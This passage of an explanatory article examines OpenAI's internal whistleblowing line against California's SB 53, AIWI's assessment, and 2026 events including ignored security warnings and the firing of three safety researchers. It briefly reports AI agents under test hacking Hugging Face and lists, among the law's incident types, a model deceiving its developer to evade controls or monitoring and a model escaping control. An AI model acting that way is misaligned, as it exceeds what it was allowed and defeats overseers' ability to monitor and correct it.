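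The board option is hard to find in the published text. The 2024 policy suggested going to a manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, and mentioned the Audit Committee only as somewhere the company itself might take a report. OpenAI may have counted this as submitting a report to the board, or staff may have access to contact details that outsiders cannot see. The 2026 policy adds more places to report, but still doesn't include a director or board committee. The independent third party is just as hard to identify. It could be EQS, the line's outside host, but EQS leaves case handling to its customers.

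The policy doesn't forbid writing to the committees without using the line. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed the SSC and the SAG directly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Unlike an employee reporting anonymously, they signed their names and had already lost their jobs.

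## Testing the line against the law and the record

OpenAI's policy lets the company choose which reports to send to its board. But *California SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to give some employees an anonymous internal channel for certain safety disclosures, and to share those disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

A "covered employee" is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

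- theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorized access to them, that leads to death, injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

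An engineer who tests new models for dangerous cyber skills is very likely a covered employee, and an accountant probably is not. A product engineer who comes across a fault by chance is a harder case. So is a contractor, because the definition mentions only employees.

OpenAI lets all its personnel use the Integrity Line. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company treats every employee as covered by SB 53, and praises it for doing so. But OpenAI could open the line to everyone without accepting that they all have rights under that law, so an employee outside the safety teams shouldn't rely on this reading.

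One of the two ways a disclosure can qualify is by showing that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

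The other is that the company has violated the state's transparency rules for AI developers, which SB 53 also created. Such a violation will often be easier to show. The engineer in the earlier example could report the skipped test as a breach of these rules without arguing that skipping it might have killed anyone. A biased model or a feature that invades privacy is an AI Safety Concern under OpenAI's policy, but it would rarely qualify under SB 53.

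The law forbids retaliation for qualifying disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention compliance departments. A Compliance officer who reviews safety reports may well count as a covered employee, but this is an inference that a lawyer should check before anyone relies on it. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still gives employees who are not covered the right to report violations.

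### Comparing the policy with the law

The table compares the main duties in SB 53 with OpenAI's policy of January 12, 2026.

| Duty under SB 53 | In the policy? | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an anonymous internal channel | Stated | All OpenAI Personnel can use the Integrity Line anonymously |
| Allow disclosures to the Attorney General and federal authorities without retaliation | Stated | Staff can go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI |
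| Update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response | Partly stated | Misconduct: an update within 30 days and word of the outcome. AI Safety Concerns: word that the review has ended |
| Share disclosures and responses with officers and directors every quarter | Absent | OpenAI may take individual reports to a board committee |
| Make an exception to quarterly sharing for an accused officer or director | Absent | OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a Misconduct report |
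| Give covered employees clear notice of their rights | Partly stated | The policy links to the law and the Attorney General's hotline, but promises no regular notice |

OpenAI may do all of this without mentioning it in the policy. SB 53 requires the company to perform these duties but not to describe them in a public document.

The difference in updates would matter most in a long case. Suppose a covered employee reports a qualifying danger on March 2 and the review ends on June 20. Under SB 53, the employee should hear from OpenAI around the start of April, May and June. Under the policy's rules for AI Safety Concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the employee in June that the review has finished. OpenAI does not regard these reviews as formal investigations, so it could argue that it has no investigation to report on. That argument looks weak because the law also requires updates on the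 actions the company has taken.

Quarterly sharing could help a reporter more. Even if Compliance closed a review because it decided that the right people had already considered the problem, a qualifying disclosure would still have to go to officers and directors. An employee who wants this should say in the report that it is a disclosure under SB 53 and name the danger or the broken commitment. Otherwise, Compliance might handle it as an ordinary safety concern.

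Under the exception for accused leaders, OpenAI does not have to share a disclosure with a director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing, but the law does not expressly forbid it from doing so. AIWI goes further than the text when it describes the exception as a requirement to escalate reports involving senior leaders separately. It also implies that developers must both give notice every year and display it at all times. The law accepts either a permanent display, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or an annual written notice that employees acknowledge.

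Violations of the transparency rules, such as unpublished documents, misleading statements and unreported incidents, carry fines of up to $1 million each. These fines do not apply to violations of the internal reporting rules. An employee who never received a monthly update would probably have to sue, and could recover legal fees if they won.

### AIWI's assessment

AIWI published a preliminary assessment of the new policy on January 27, 2026. It had already evaluated the 2024 version against the EU's whistleblowing directive and best-practice principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, and compared that version with OpenAI's survey answers.

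Specialists in whistleblowing contributed to and reviewed that evaluation. They included Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who convened the work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems; Jennifer Gibson, who co-founded a nonprofit for whistleblowers in technology; and Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer in San Francisco. Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee who faced retaliation for whistleblowing, and two people from the German organization that hosts AIWI also took part.

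AIWI checked the 2026 version against its 13 recommendations and found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. The critical improvements were the Compliance team's central role, the separate category for AI Safety Concerns, and the new deadlines. AIWI regards the first two as only partial fixes. OpenAI may not have made the changes on AIWI's advice, because the company said a revision was already under way when it received the findings.

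AIWI still saw several gaps:

- **Independence:** it is unclear how far Compliance can act independently of Legal, HR and executives.
- **Appeals:** the policy gives a dissatisfied reporter no way to appeal or to go directly to the SSC.
- **Enforceability:** OpenAI has not made its ban on Retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require.
- **Statistics:** OpenAI promises no regular figures on the system to the board, staff or the public.

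Whether the policy is enforceable could matter most to someone who loses their job. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them without showing good cause. An employee dismissed after filing a report might therefore be unable to sue OpenAI for breaking its own policy, and would need to rely on a statute such as SB 53. AIWI also notes that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, which could keep the company's internal discussions of a report out of a retaliation case.

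AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, though there were few published policies to compare it with. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. Another company could have a stronger unpublished policy, although AIWI thought this unlikely when it reviewed OpenAI's 2024 version.

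The assessment reviews the written policy, and AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may have good practices the policy leaves out. It promised a fuller evaluation, which it would show to OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also warned that well-informed insiders might avoid the line, especially for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

### The figures Congress asked for

Figures on how people have used the line would answer some questions that the policy cannot. In their letter of August 8, 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for answers by August 22 to five questions:

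- What had OpenAI done to tell employees about the line?
- How many reports had it received?
- How many of those had gone to the board?
- What was the outcome?
- Had OpenAI formally or informally penalized any of the employees involved?

OpenAI may have replied to the two lawmakers privately. But AIWI's *AI Companies*, which compares six developers, lists only OpenAI as having a public whistleblowing policy and none of the six as publishing outcomes. At the time of that comparison, outsiders therefore still had no regular figures for judging the line.

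The total number of reports would be hard to interpret on its own. A low number could mean that OpenAI has few problems, or that staff don't know about the line or don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at several AI companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. These findings are not specific to OpenAI.

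A high number of reports might be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines. The correlation might arise because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

The number of reports sent to the board would be more informative if OpenAI also published the types of report. Directors don't need to see most complaints about expenses, but it would be worrying if the line had received twenty serious safety reports and none had reached them. OpenAI can't fully answer the question about penalties if it really can't identify anonymous reporters, because it wouldn't know whether it had penalized one of them for something else.

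In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state. The summary will not include reports made only through the Integrity Line, and because the information will be anonymized and aggregated, it may not show how many reports concerned OpenAI.

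### Two warnings by email

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives to warn about security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

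These employees raised their concerns through open discussion, which OpenAI prefers for safety concerns, but the decision didn't change. A report to the Integrity Line might not have changed it either. Senior executives had received the warning and rejected it, so Compliance's reviewers could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision. A referral to the SSC would have put the problem before people who had not already decided in favor of speed.

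The warnings were also slow to become public. Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI about its security before the Times published its story, and OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar and other House Democrats later wrote that the reply did not mention the warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### The firings of October 2026

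On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a program manager.

The three published their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council on October 8. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They added that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was going on, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with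 executives and board members and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the company's IT staff did not remove that access when she asked. According to the letter, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about a new model design to the news site The Information.

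They worried about the colleagues they had left behind. They wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" could now lead to dismissal, nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed. They asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. It announced that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader agreed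 with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Korbak and Balesni give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he called the firings pretextual. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune and did not disclose its specific reasons.

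OpenAI's explanation could be true even if the three had also raised concerns, since people who raise concerns can still mishandle information. The company may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people it found inconvenient. To judge this, outsiders would need to see which information the three shared, what the rules were at the time, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same.

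Constantin reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, raised some of those questions in a letter to Altman on October 29. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13.

Koch (2026) and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that companies should not do so. Their example is OpenAI, which they say promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch leads AIWI, which had praised OpenAI's policy in January. The example is a fair reason to want outside oversight, but it does not establish that OpenAI's stated grounds for the firings were false.

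### What the firings mean for someone using the line

Neither the letter nor OpenAI's explanations to the press mention the Integrity Line, so the case provides no evidence about whether the line keeps people anonymous or whether Compliance handles reports well. The case is more informative about the limits of the protection around the line.

METR and similar groups are neither outside authorities under OpenAI's policy nor recipients listed in SB 53. An employee who takes a concern to such a group without permission may not be protected by either, even if the concern is correct. Korbak says he had permission because "talking to METR was my job". Someone in a similar role would be safer with written approval for what they may share.

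SB 53 could still apply if a covered employee had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager. In court, the employee would first have to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A dated record of the disclosure would help the employee. An anonymous report might make the case harder to prove, because the employee would need to show that the company knew or suspected who had filed it.

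The case is also relevant to which device an employee uses to make a report. Constantin wrote that before dismissing the researchers, OpenAI reportedly went through their personal phones and learned that they had set their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt to delete themselves. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, which had examined the Hugging Face attack with METR. Using a personal phone keeps a visit to the Integrity Line out of the company's network records, but someone who later examined the phone could find evidence of the visit in the browsing history or a saved draft.

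If the three are right that their former colleagues are afraid to speak, some may use the line because it lets them withhold their names. Others may distrust any channel that OpenAI runs. A change in the number of reports after October 2026 could help show which response was more common, but OpenAI would have to publish the figures.
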